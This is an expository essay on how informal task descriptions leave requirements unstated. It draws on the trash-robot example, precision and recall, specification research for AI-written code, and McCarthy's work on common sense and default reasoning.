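# Turning an informal task into a defined solution: unstated assumptions, common-sense inference and four standards of success

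## What an informal task leaves unsaid

People usually describe tasks in ordinary words, without giving an exact test for success. Such a description is an *informal task*. A *specification* states what counts as a solution, exactly enough that somebody can check a result against it. Turning an informal task into a specification is an old problem in software engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). Speakers leave most of what they want unsaid, and a listener who fills in the rest however they like is likely to do something nobody wanted.

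The problem takes its present form from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth. *Designing Agents*, a section of the third edition (Poole and Mackworth, 2023), gives "deliver parcels promptly when they arrive" and "fix whatever is wrong with the electrical system of the home" as examples of informal tasks. Neither task includes a test for success. An hour may be prompt for a book but late for ice cream, and two electricians could disagree about whether a socket behind the wardrobe counts as something wrong.

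On their account, the designer of a system has four jobs: to determine what constitutes a solution, to represent the task in a way a computer can reason about, to have the computer produce an output, and to interpret that output as a solution. The designer should do the first job before thinking about computers at all, and nobody can interpret an output as a solution until it is done. The first edition, in its section *Knowledge Representation*, describes this first job by saying that the designer must "flesh out the task".

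All software designers face the problem of what an informal task leaves unsaid, but it is more acute in AI. Poole and Mackworth explain that an AI representation typically states what the computer should compute and leaves open how. A programmer who writes out every step settles many open points along the way, often without noticing. When a machine searches for its own way to meet a stated condition, whatever the designer left out of the condition stays open, and the search may return any solution that the condition allows.

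### The trash robot and the resort agent

Poole and Mackworth add that the unspecified parts "cannot be filled in arbitrarily". In one of their two examples, a user asks a delivery robot to take all of the trash to the garbage can. The robot takes everything there, including the chairs, the post and a laptop. The user is not pleased, although the robot has done what the user literally asked for, since all of the trash is now at the garbage can.

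Two measures from information retrieval, the study of searching collections of documents, quantify the failure. *Recall* is the fraction of the relevant items that a system finds. *Precision* is the fraction of the items it returns that are relevant. If a room holds 100 objects and 10 of them are trash, a robot that takes everything has a recall of 10/10 = 1.0 and a precision of 10/100 = 0.1. The table compares it with a robot that takes the 12 objects it rates most likely to be trash, and with a robot that never moves.

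| What the robot takes | Trash taken | Other objects taken | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Its 12 best guesses | 9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

*Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, from a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, points out that a system can always reach a recall of 1 by returning every document for every query. The textbook also warns against using the share of items classified correctly instead. By that measure, the robot that never moves classifies 90 of 100 objects correctly. The harmonic mean of precision and recall works better, giving 0.18 to the robot that takes everything and 0.82 to the robot that takes 12 objects.

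However, taking everything may be the only way for a robot that is unsure what is trash to guarantee that all the trash has gone. Suppose the robot recognises the 10 pieces of trash with certainty and gives each of the other 90 objects, such as an old envelope or an empty box, a 1 percent chance of being trash too. If these chances are independent and it leaves all 90 behind, it would estimate the probability that it has left no trash as 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.40. If the user would tolerate a 5 percent risk, the robot could leave up to five objects. To guarantee that no trash is left, it must take all 90, because it isn't certain about any of them. A better recogniser would change the numbers, but a guarantee would still require the robot to take every object that it thought had any chance of being trash.

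A user who tells a robot to "take all of the trash" makes clear that it should leave no trash behind, but doesn't say that it should take *only* the trash. This second requirement is an *unstated assumption*, a condition the result must meet to be acceptable but that the speaker did not express. Poole and Mackworth write that much work in AI aims at computers that can reach commonsense conclusions about such assumptions.

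Their other example is a trading agent, a program that looks things up and makes deals on a user's behalf. A user asks it for all the information about resorts that may have unsanitary food practices, and it returns everything it can find about every resort, which includes all that the user requested. The word "may" makes matters worse, because an agent with incomplete records can't rule out a dirty kitchen at any resort, so returning everything is arguably even correct. The user still has to do the sorting that the agent was meant to do, though the extra information does no damage like that of the laptop in the bin. In the first edition's *Defining a Solution*, the user asked about resorts with "health issues", which is even looser because it could include a polluted beach or a flu outbreak among the staff. The later wording removed that ambiguity but kept "may".

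People differ in how many irrelevant results they will tolerate. According to *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, typical web searchers want every result on the first page to be relevant but have no interest in seeing every relevant document. Paralegals and intelligence analysts will accept fairly low precision to get high recall. A family choosing a holiday and a lawyer preparing a claim against a hotel chain could type the same request about resorts and want different lists.

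### A formal statement

Let *d* be a task description and *I(d)* the set of its interpretations, where an *interpretation* is a reading of the description that settles every open point. Each interpretation *i* determines a set *A(i)* of acceptable behaviours. The speaker intends one interpretation, *i\**, in *I(d)*. The description is *underspecified* when some behaviour is in *A(i)* for some *i* in *I(d)* but not in *A(i\*)*. Such a behaviour satisfies the description on at least one reading, but the speaker would reject it.

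The words alone do not identify *i\**, because the speaker could have uttered the same *d* while meaning any other member of *I(d)*. The information that identifies the intended reading has to come from the situation, general knowledge, or the speaker.

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) uses *H* for the set of all solutions that meet the stated requirements and *H\** for the set of solutions that the user really wants. The paper is about computer programs, but the notation also applies to the trash robot. If the stated requirement is that the robot must remove all 10 pieces of trash, it may also remove any selection of the other 90 objects, so *H* contains 2⁹⁰ different loads, which is more than 10²⁷. *H\** contains one of them, or a few if the user wouldn't mind losing something like an old envelope.

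A listener need not know which reading of a request is right if the same behaviour is acceptable on every reading. Whether two readings conflict can depend on the case. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a requirement as ambiguous for a programmer only if two plausible interpretations give different outputs for at least one input. The paper gives the example of a request to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program that drops every repeated number returns [1, 3, 5], and a program that keeps one copy of each returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The two programs agree on any list without repeats, so a tester who tried only such lists would not discover the ambiguity.

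### Ambiguity, omission and contradiction

The request about duplicates is a case of *ambiguity*, where the speaker's words have more than one meaning. In an *omission*, the speaker leaves out a needed detail. Wu and colleagues give the example of a function that should return a list "with elements incremented by a number", where the request doesn't specify the number. In a *contradiction*, the stated requirements conflict. One line asks for a list with each element increased by 1, but the accompanying example turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5]. No program satisfies both, so *H* is empty, and the listener has to guess which requirement the speaker would give up.

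Researchers draw these borders in different places. Wu and colleagues treat every incomplete problem as also ambiguous, because a missing requirement always allows unwanted solutions. Yang and colleagues class omitted detail as a type of ambiguity they call vagueness. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, separate the two. They call a request ambiguous if it has several valid readings, each with a complete answer, and underspecified if nobody can carry it out until someone supplies the missing information. The distinction is useful in practice because a listener who sees two meanings of "duplicate" can write down both and choose, while a listener told to "use the latest dataset" without knowing where the datasets are has no options to choose between.

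An omission can also hide a contradiction. Meyer (2018), in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, revisits a small text-formatting problem set by the computer scientist Peter Naur. The program must break lines only where the text already has a blank or a line break, fill each line as far as possible, and let no line exceed a maximum length. Naur did not mention words longer than the maximum. If a text contains such a word, no output can obey all the rules. Two critics of Naur replaced his statement with one four times as long, in which Meyer found plenty of new faults. He observes that each explanation added to fill a possible gap creates more sources of confusion.

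Omissions are also often invisible. Pu and colleagues mention a request to find all users between the ages of 18 and 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request to find all users, which is a different task but still clear and complete, so someone who reads only the shortened version can't tell that anything is missing.

In a small demonstration in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) asked a language model (a system trained on text to produce text) for a function that computes the volume of a triangular prism, then introduced different flaws into the request. When they left out "triangular", the model wrote a function that expected the caller to supply the area of the base. When they mixed a demand for code with a demand for a written formula, the function returned both. When they called the prism a three-sided form stretched across a distance, the model computed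 only the area of a triangle. Each time the output was a program, with no objection to the request.

What is missing from a task matters as well as how it is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a full task description into a goal, a context and constraints, any of which a speaker may leave ambiguous or omit. Pu and colleagues use a similar division and give everyday examples. "Write the summary" leaves the goal open because it doesn't specify the reader or the length. "Book a reasonable flight" leaves open a constraint, the budget. "Send the report to the team" relies on context because it assumes the listener knows which team.

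Huang and colleagues tested how much each part matters by running five language models on 48 computer tasks and blurring or removing one part at a time. When the goal was unclear, the models' task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the rate at which the models kept to the constraints fell by 73.0 points. That last drop was so large partly because the researchers placed forbidden tools within the models' reach and judged the models by rules that the instructions blurred or left out. Still, the models failed in the same way as the trash robot, which finishes the job and so looks successful to anyone who checks only that the trash is gone.

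### What the speaker could supply

Whether asking the speaker would help depends on what the speaker knows. Often they could answer at once, on points such as which team or dataset they mean, or whether cardboard counts as trash. *Unknown knowns*, the abstract of a panel on tacit knowledge in requirements engineering (the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should do), lists reasons why people don't share such knowledge. They may withhold it for some advantage, not realise its value, try to express it and fail, or not know that they have it. A direct question easily recovers a detail that somebody forgot to mention, but it works poorly for knowledge the speaker cannot put into words. Any speaker would also instantly confirm an endless number of things they have never thought about. For example, the robot's owner does not want the trash to go out through a closed window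 or spend the night in the neighbour's garden.

Other gaps involve facts the speaker doesn't know. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, describe a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent, a language model that reads, changes and runs software by itself, to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a plain retry charges the customer twice. The owner doesn't know this, and might well have said yes if the agent had asked whether to charge again after a timeout.

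Liu and colleagues define the *true requirements* of a task as a set of tests *r₁, …, rₙ*, each of which yields 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. The outcome is the product of these values, so a single failure makes it 0. The *stated requirements* come from the user's partial and possibly mistaken understanding, and the *specification gap* is the difference between the true and stated requirements. The agent works from a third set, its *inferred requirements*. The gap may close late, when delivered work fails visibly and the user learns from it (a customer complains about the double charge), or early, when the agent finds the evidence in the project before delivering anything. In 56 percent of the 100 coding sessions they analysed, the opening instruction fell short of the true requirements.

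This fits imperfectly with the formal statement above, which assumed that the intended reading *i\** belongs to *I(d)*. The shop owner did intend a plain retry. For *i\** to be the reading that counts, we have to define it as the one the speaker would endorse on learning the relevant facts, which may not be a reading the words naturally suggest. This definition also makes it harder to say who is entitled to identify *i\**.

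The person setting a task may not even have an intended reading yet. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an invented case in which a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this is not what was needed but cannot say what was, and over two further exchanges the request becomes a call to the client and then a short summary for a meeting. According to the paper, the manager had not settled on an intention when making the request, so no wording could have conveyed it. The manager may instead have known what was needed but been unable to find the words, and an observer would find it hard to tell which was true. The abstract of *Requirements elicitation towards the unknown unknowns*, a survey of ways to draw requirements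 out of people, calls requirements that nobody yet knows about the most difficult question of all.

### Points on which any choice will do

The warning against arbitrary filling-in has exceptions, because a speaker may not care how some details are settled. *Don't Know / Don't Care nondeterminism*, a teaching note from Saarland University, gives the example of a teacher who tells a class that one of them must clean the board. The teacher wants one pupil to do it and does not care which. In the note's computing example, a user who saves a file does not care which disk block it goes to, although once the operating system has started writing to one block it should stay with it. The trash robot is likewise free to choose which bag to lift first. The speaker is indifferent on a point when every way of settling it leads to a behaviour in *A(i\*)*. On other points only some of the choices do, so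 an arbitrary choice may lead to a behaviour outside that set.

A speaker's indifference usually has limits, which also go unstated. The teacher would care if the chosen pupil had an arm in plaster, and the order of the bags would matter if one of them leaked. So a listener who decides that an open point doesn't matter still needs to watch for cases where it does.

Pu and colleagues sort these gaps by experiment. They delete a piece of information from a complete task, run agents on what remains several times, and compare the end states. If every run fails, the missing piece is *outcome-critical* (unless the runs all reach the same end state, which may mean that the deletion has produced a new task). If some runs succeed and the end states differ, it is *divergent*. If the runs succeed and all reach the same end state, it is *benign*. This helps in deciding whether a gap is worth an interruption,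 but a benign detail can still matter a great deal. It may count as benign because every agent in the trial guessed it correctly, and a weaker agent might not.

### Who fills the gap, and how good the result must be

An agent's designer can settle some of the points that matter in advance, but the agent may have to settle others. Poole and Mackworth distinguish the designer's knowledge from the agent's. A car-painting robot that always paints the same parts needs almost no knowledge of its own because its designer settled everything beforehand, but it would not notice if a different part came down the line. A flexible agent that accepts new tasks while it is running gets requests its designer never saw. Someone could still try to complete each specification before work starts, or write general default assumptions in logic. Otherwise the agent has to infer what the speaker meant, fall back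 on defaults learned from text, or ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of how research agents respond to vague queries, records whether an agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of having noticed a gap.

The other question is what standard the result should meet, or, as the first edition's *Knowledge Representation* puts it, "How good must a solution be?" The user may want the best possible result, one that is good enough, one that is close to the best, or one that is likely to be right. The choice of standard also affects how much harm an unfilled gap can do. The trash robot had to empty the room only because the user demanded a guarantee. If the user had accepted one or two missed pieces of trash, the robot could have left all 90 doubtful objects in place and still been about 94 percent sure of success.

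## The view that the specification should be completed first

One response to the trash robot is that the owner or a designer should have turned the request into an exact statement of what counts as done before anyone switched the robot on. On this view, determining what constitutes a solution, the step that Poole and Mackworth put first, is entirely a job for people.

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) defended formal notation against people who hoped to instruct computers in their native tongues. These people blamed the machine for obeying instructions that a moment's thought would have shown to be mistaken. Dijkstra thought they were wrong to blame its obedience. A badly chosen interface can increase the work for both the person and the machine, because they also have to communicate with each other, so switching to ordinary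 language does not necessarily just shift work from one to the other. He preferred a narrow interface, which allows only a small and well-defined set of messages.

Dijkstra also thought that formal notation helps the people who use it. Manipulating a formal text means following only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. High-level programming languages already produced error messages for many silly mistakes that would earlier have led to wrong answers. He also claimed that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that mathematics advanced again once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole had designed symbols for it. He covered this history in a few lines and gave no evidence that notation was the cause.

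Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. People have since made them: language models now write working programs from a sentence or two. His worry about using them has held up better. When Larbi and colleagues damaged a request for a function, the model returned a program each time without reporting a problem, which is the kind of undetected mistake Dijkstra had in mind.

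However, exact notation doesn't supply a missing assumption. "For every object *x*, if *x* is trash, then *x* is at the garbage can" is exact, but the robot that also throws out the laptop satisfies it. Its advantage over the owner's sentence is that someone can work out which outcomes satisfy it, notice that throwing out the laptop is one of them, and change the condition to "*x* is at the garbage can if and only if *x* is trash".

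### What a check needs

A simpler argument comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. Let *s(x, y)* be true when *y* is an acceptable output for input *x*. A program *p* is correct with respect to *s* when *s(x, p(x))* is true for every input *x*. Without *s*, there is nothing to prove or refute. Someone can still say whether they like an output, but they can't do that for every input, and their standard may change.

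In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) compares three ways of using a specification. Testing tries the program on a finite number of inputs. A runtime check evaluates the specification each time the program runs, so it catches an error only when the error occurs. A proof covers all possible inputs but needs a more detailed specification and more powerful tools.

Even a proof only shows that the program satisfies *s*. As *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out, nobody can formally guarantee that a program does what the user intended if the intention exists only in the user's mind and in an imperfect description. The paper imagines an oracle that turns any description into the formal specification that best matches it. Even then, a wish the user left out of the description would also be missing from the specification, so there would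 be no way to check for it. The formal-methods argument therefore shows why a specification is needed, but it can't show that a particular one is right.

### Specifications for AI-written code

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks the problem has become more urgent because AI tools write code faster than people can review it, and the code usually looks right. He proposes *intent formalization*, which means automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. This relaxes Dijkstra's position considerably, since a language model may draft the exact specification and the user may only have to approve it.

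The specifications vary in how completely they define the task. For the request to remove duplicates, a single test could require that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. A code contract would cover every list by requiring the result to contain all and only the numbers that occur exactly once in the input. The computer checks this contract whenever the program runs. A logical contract states such conditions in a language built for proof, so that a verifier can check them for all inputs in advance. The most complete specifications are written in a specialised language and are detailed enough for a tool to generate correct code from them.

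Lahiri collects results for most of these. In work from 2024, conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. A 2025 system called 3DGen translated the prose standards for 20 network formats into a specialised language and produced verified parsers, the programs that read incoming data. VeriStruct, from 2026, verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data.

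Checking the specifications themselves is harder, because only the user can say whether they are right. Researchers use two partial measures. A specification is *sound* for a set of tests if it accepts every correct output in the set. Its *completeness* is the fraction of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects.

Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so the correct output is [2, 3]. If someone tests the specification on four wrong outputs, [ ], [2], [2, 3, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it rejects only the last two, so its completeness on this test is 0.5. Changing its "if" to "if and only if", which also requires the result to include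 every common element, raises the score to 1.0. The trash robot's instruction let it take too much, whereas the original specification lets a program return too little. The score depends on which wrong outputs someone thinks to try, and four obvious ones may not include the error a real program would make.

A system called TiCoder brings the user in earlier. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and shows the user proposed tests to accept or reject. In a 2024 study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder, up from 40 percent without it, and reported less mental effort. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and Lahiri helped build the system. He acknowledges that current results mostly concern self-contained functions. Real software changes stored data, waits for other programs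 and has years of existing behaviour to preserve, and it is often unclear what a complete specification of it would look like.

### Letting a tool complete the description

Two years before Dijkstra's note appeared in print, Balzer, Goldman and Wile (1977) argued in *Informality in Program Specifications* that people should be allowed to leave things out of a specification. They also wanted a formal specification at the end, but they didn't think a person should have to write all of it. In a companion paper, *Meta-Evaluation as a Tool for Program Understanding*, they observe that formal specifications always start from an informal version, whose writer has left out whatever the reader can supposedly infer from context.

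After studying many real specifications in English, Balzer and colleagues concluded that they differed from formal ones mainly in using *partial descriptions*, which a reader has to complete from the surrounding text. They argued that partial descriptions are shorter and direct attention to what matters, and that people already know how to write them. They are also easier to change, because formalising a description spreads each piece of information across many places. Balzer and colleagues put maintenance at about 70 percent of the lifetime cost of a large system, so it would help if people could edit the informal version and have a tool formalise it again.

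If a partial description has no valid completion, it conflicts with its context. If it has exactly one, the tool can fill it in. If it has several, the context isn't enough to choose between them, and the tool has to ask the user.

Their prototype took English sentences that somebody had already marked up with brackets, which spared it the work of parsing grammar. It then went through three phases:

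1. The *Linguistic* phase separated descriptions of things (an office, a message) from descriptions of what to do with them, and completed the descriptions of things.
2. The *Planning* phase put the operations in order. It used rules such as that something must produce an item before anything consumes it. It also assumed that the program must use every operation described, since otherwise the user would have had no reason to describe it.
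3. The *Meta-Evaluation* phase filled the remaining gaps by *symbolic execution*, which means running a program on symbols that stand for any input instead of on actual data.

In the last phase, the system had an ordered list of possible completions for each gap. It chose the first, continued the symbolic run, and checked the result against rules of *well-formedness*, the conditions that any sensible program meets. For instance, both branches of a condition must be able to run. If a choice broke a rule, the system tried the next one on the list, and when a list ran out, it went back to the previous gap and changed that choice. It could check some rules, such as the rule that a procedure must use all its parameters, only when the whole program was complete. To keep the work manageable, the system ran each loop only once, for a generic element, and marked the effects of each branch as merely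 possible.

One of their two examples, both from real specification manuals, was a system that searches messages for keywords and distributes them to offices. The text requires each message to be sent to the "assigned" offices but doesn't specify what the offices are assigned to, and elsewhere it assigns offices both to messages and to keywords. The prototype inferred that distribution follows assignment and so must use its result, a set of offices for the current message. The text also requires all line feeds (the characters that start a new line) to be replaced with spaces, but doesn't specify where. The prototype inferred from the context that this meant the text of the message, and from the plural that it should repeat the replacement for each line feed.

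The other example, a program that extracts transmission times from the schedule of a shared satellite channel, had fewer gaps:

| Kind of gap | Message system | Satellite channel |
|---|---|---|
| Missing operand (what an action applies to) | 18 | 7 |
| Incomplete reference | 22 | 12 |
| Implicit conversion between types | 9 | 3 |
| Change of terminology | 3 | 0 |
| Refinement or elaboration | 2 | 0 |
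| Implicit order of steps | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 61 | 26 |

The prototype resolved 60 of the 61 points in the message system correctly. On the remaining one, it distributed the edited text of each message, stripped of punctuation, instead of the original. It had no way to represent an object's earlier state, so it could not choose the original message.

The system got 60 of 61 decisions right, but its one error meant that a user would have received every message without punctuation. Under the all-or-nothing rule of Liu and colleagues, the program fails. If each decision had an independent 60/61 chance of being right, a program with 61 decisions would be entirely right only about 36 percent of the time. The rules of well-formedness couldn't have caught the error, because a program that sends out edited messages is well formed. Balzer and colleagues similarly concluded that such a tool must let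 users see and test its assumptions.

In the satellite example, the prototype detected an omission that a careful human reader had apparently missed. It checked whether the program produced every part of each schedule entry and found that nothing produced the length of a transmission. The original specification had left this out, and the prototype had no means of filling the gap.

Two examples can't show how well the method generalises, especially as the researchers added new capabilities to the prototype whenever it failed on an example. They acknowledged this and warned readers not to assume that the prototype would handle new examples of similar complexity.

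### Building changes what people ask for

Balzer later challenged the idea of a finished specification on different grounds. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, he and Swartout reject the claim that people should complete the specification before implementation begins. Sometimes the available technology forces a change to the specification. A stack, a collection from which a program always takes the most recently added item, has no size limit in the abstract. If a programmer stores it in an array, a block of memory of fixed size, it may acquire a maximum depth that was not in the specification. At other times, the implementation reveals a possible improvement. A programmer who adds a search command to an editor may reuse an existing pattern-matching routine and find that it also handles wild cards, symbols that match any text. The user might well want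 this feature, even though nobody had thought to ask for it.

A defender of the view can answer that these are reasons to revise a specification, and that someone should still write the revision down and get it approved before relying on the program. A user would want to hear about a change such as the limit on the stack. In a different defence, Berry and Wing (1984) note that people have produced good software both by specifying first and by prototyping first. They suggest that both methods work because the final implementation is the second time anyone has thought carefully about the problem. If that is right, an early specification is worth writing even if it turns out to be wrong. But a throwaway program might serve the same purpose, which weakens the case for exactness in particular.

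### The architect's missing criteria

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem, including a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way of applying it, and a space of possible states in which to search for the solution. An architect designing an original house starts with neither the criterion nor the space. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which Simon says the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. The possible materials include wood, marble, ice and camel hides, and any list of them could be incomplete.

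The architect discovers requirements as the work goes on. The requirement that the house stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside comes up only when the architect considers the heating. By then the architect is working on a small problem with a clear test. Simon describes the whole task as well structured in the small but ill structured in the large. He also notes the risk that a later decision may undo an earlier one without anybody noticing, and that some requirements may never come to mind.

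Still, Simon's account leaves much room for specifications. He holds that the problems people meet in the world are ill-structured, and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a problem solver. The architect does write a specification, one part at a time. Simon also quotes a description of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments added their requirements in turn, found that these conflicted, and compromised at round-table meetings. The navy had drawings and specifications for the whole ship before the design went to the Board for approval. It finished the specification before construction began, but could not have done so without first working through the design.

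That reply works less well for software. A ship's plans are much cheaper than the ship, but a software design detailed enough to settle every point may already be a program. Balzer and colleagues say this about their own formal specifications, which a computer can run. Requiring a complete specification before a coding agent starts can therefore leave the user doing most of the agent's work.

### When stating the problem picks the solution

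Rittel and Webber (1973) argue in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that stating a social policy problem already amounts to choosing a solution. Suppose a city's roads are jammed every morning. If planners describe the problem as too little road, they will build more, and if they describe it as too many cars, they may charge drivers or run more buses. They could make either description exact, for example by requiring an average speed of 30 kilometres an hour, but that target would favour drivers over people who live beside the road. Rittel and Webber add that a plural society has no undisputed public good or objective definition of equity by which to judge a policy correct.

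One can accept this and still want planners to state their criteria, because a written target at least shows residents what somebody has chosen for them and gives them something to object to. But planners can't claim that meeting the target proves the policy right. The objection also applies only to some tasks. Whether a function should keep one copy of each duplicate doesn't depend on anyone's idea of justice, and there's little left to dispute once the user has said which they want.

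### Where the view fits

The network parsers that 3DGen produced are close to an ideal case for completing the specification first. Their formats are published, and many other programs depend on those formats staying the same. People can test whether a parser accepts the right data, and a mistake may let an attacker into the system. It makes sense to spend weeks on a specification that will protect many users for years.

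Stability matters because a specification can outlast its purpose. In *The Problem with Problems*, Cox (2020) complains that the usual formal description of a problem gives a starting state, a goal and the available actions, but not the reason for the goal. In his example, a planner has the goal of putting block A on block B but has no information about why anyone would want that. If the world changes, it adapts its plan to reach the same arrangement, because a person gave it that goal. Cox contrasts this with a planner that puts a triangular block on top of a house as a roof, to keep out the rain. A planner with this reason could at least work out whether anyone still needed a roof.

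The view fits household chores and exploratory work much less well. What counts as trash changes from week to week, and classifying every object in the room would take the owner longer than carrying the trash out. A longer list of rules may not help much, since language models follow requirements less well as more are listed. The owner could still write down the few points on which a mistake would be serious, such as never throwing away electronics or unopened post. That would have saved the laptop, but the robot would still have had to work out what to do about the chairs.

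## The view that default assumptions can be written in logic

No owner could list everything a trash robot should leave alone. The computer scientist John McCarthy hoped people could write down common-sense knowledge once, as sentences of logic, instead of writing such a list for each task. A program would then use this knowledge whenever a request left something out. In 1959 he proposed a program called the advice taker, which people could improve by telling it facts. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, repeats his 1959 definition that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it.

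He preferred sentences to program code because one fact can serve many purposes, and the person who supplies it doesn't need to know how the program will use it. In 1990, a database of general facts that any program could use was still a goal.

### The missing bridge and the barometer

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. The computer scientist Saul Amarel represented each state of the puzzle by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. All six can get across in eleven crossings.

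In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. Told that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, the dunce replies that it doesn't rule one out. When the setter excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When the setter gives up and reveals the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

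The setter could keep adding exclusions, but McCarthy calls this cheating, since people solve the puzzle without them. He suspects that the only wording without loopholes would amount to Amarel's representation written out in English, in which case the setter would have done much of the solver's work.

His other example is an exam question that asks for the height of a building, using a barometer. The examiner wants students to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom. McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, lists six other answers:

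1. Drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall.
2. Compare the lengths of the barometer's shadow and the building's.
3. Climb down the building on a rope, using the barometer as a measuring rod.
4. Lower the barometer to the ground on a string and measure the string.
5. Offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the height.
6. Ignore the barometer, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

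The first five answers satisfy the words of the question. The student should infer from the setting, a physics exam, that the barometer is there to measure air pressure. A builder who needed the height might be happy with the janitor's answer, so the right assumption depends on who is asking and why. McCarthy suggests that a program could assume that a thing is irrelevant unless the program's facts, including the fact that this is a physics exam, show otherwise. He adds that formalising relevance usefully "promises to be difficult".

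### What nobody wants to write down

The *qualification problem* is how to avoid stating every condition an action needs to succeed. A rowboat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another condition to add. McCarthy (2000), in *Concepts of Logical AI*, observes that boarding an aeroplane requires having a ticket, which is easy to state, and wearing clothes, which should stay unstated unless it somehow comes up.

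The *frame problem* is how to avoid stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of John, who wakes up and then eats breakfast. An axiom that waking makes a person awake doesn't imply that John is still awake after breakfast. Someone would have to add that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. With 50 kinds of action and 200 facts that might change, a complete theory could need up to 10,000 such statements. Davis (1990), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, explains that even in a toy world of blocks, a program needs some way to infer that putting one block on another leaves the rest where they were.

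The two problems arise together in household tasks. A robot that plans to carry a bag to the garbage bin must assume that nothing will stop it from lifting the bag and that the bin will still be there when it arrives.

### Why deduction cannot withdraw a conclusion

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, which means that if a conclusion *q* follows from a set of sentences *A*, it also follows from any larger set *B* that contains *A*. This is because a proof of *q* from *A* uses only sentences in *A*, and all of them are also in *B*.

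Ordinary logic is a poor way to state defaults. If a program has the rule that people can cross rivers in any boat, learning that a boat leaks won't cancel the conclusion that they can cross in it. At most, it will produce a contradiction. If the rule lists every condition, the program must establish that the boat has no leak, that the oars fit, and so on before it can apply the rule.

*Nonmonotonic* reasoning allows new information to cancel a conclusion. If a customer asks a carpenter for a bird cage, the carpenter concludes that it should have a top. The carpenter drops this conclusion after learning that the bird is a penguin, although the request has not changed.

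Some people thought that probabilities could handle these assumptions too, since a bridge near the missionaries is merely unlikely. McCarthy replied that people usually think of the normal reading, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider the strange possibilities or how likely each one is. His reply explains how someone arrives at a first reading, but it doesn't help the robot decide what to do with the doubtful envelope. That decision depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

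### Three ways to write a default

Under the *closed-world assumption*, a program treats a basic statement as false if it can't derive that statement from its database. Passengers likewise conclude that there is no train at 3.15 if the timetable doesn't list one, so the railway doesn't need to print all the times when no train leaves.

This works only if the database is complete. McCarthy's 1990 article includes a short program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, that classifies a container as sterile if it cannot find a living bacterium there. Its database lists two bacteria in each of two containers, and heat has killed those in the first. The program correctly classifies the first container as sterile and the second as not sterile. But it would also classify a third container as sterile if nobody had examined it, since the database would list no bacteria there.

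The logician Raymond Reiter wrote defaults as separate rules, of the form

α : Mβ / γ

where M means "it is consistent to assume". Someone who believes α, and can consistently assume β, should conclude γ. The rule for boats is *Boat(x)* : M *Usable(x)* / *Usable(x)*, so a boat is usable if nothing known implies otherwise. Applying such rules until no more of them apply gives an *extension*, a consistent set of beliefs that a reasoner could hold.

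Sometimes there are several extensions. Suppose that Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. Reiter proposed that a reasoner would pick one extension and keep it until new information forced a change. Hanks and McDermott object that no procedure can isolate a single extension in general. They accept only conclusions that hold in every extension, so they leave open whether Nixon is a pacifist.

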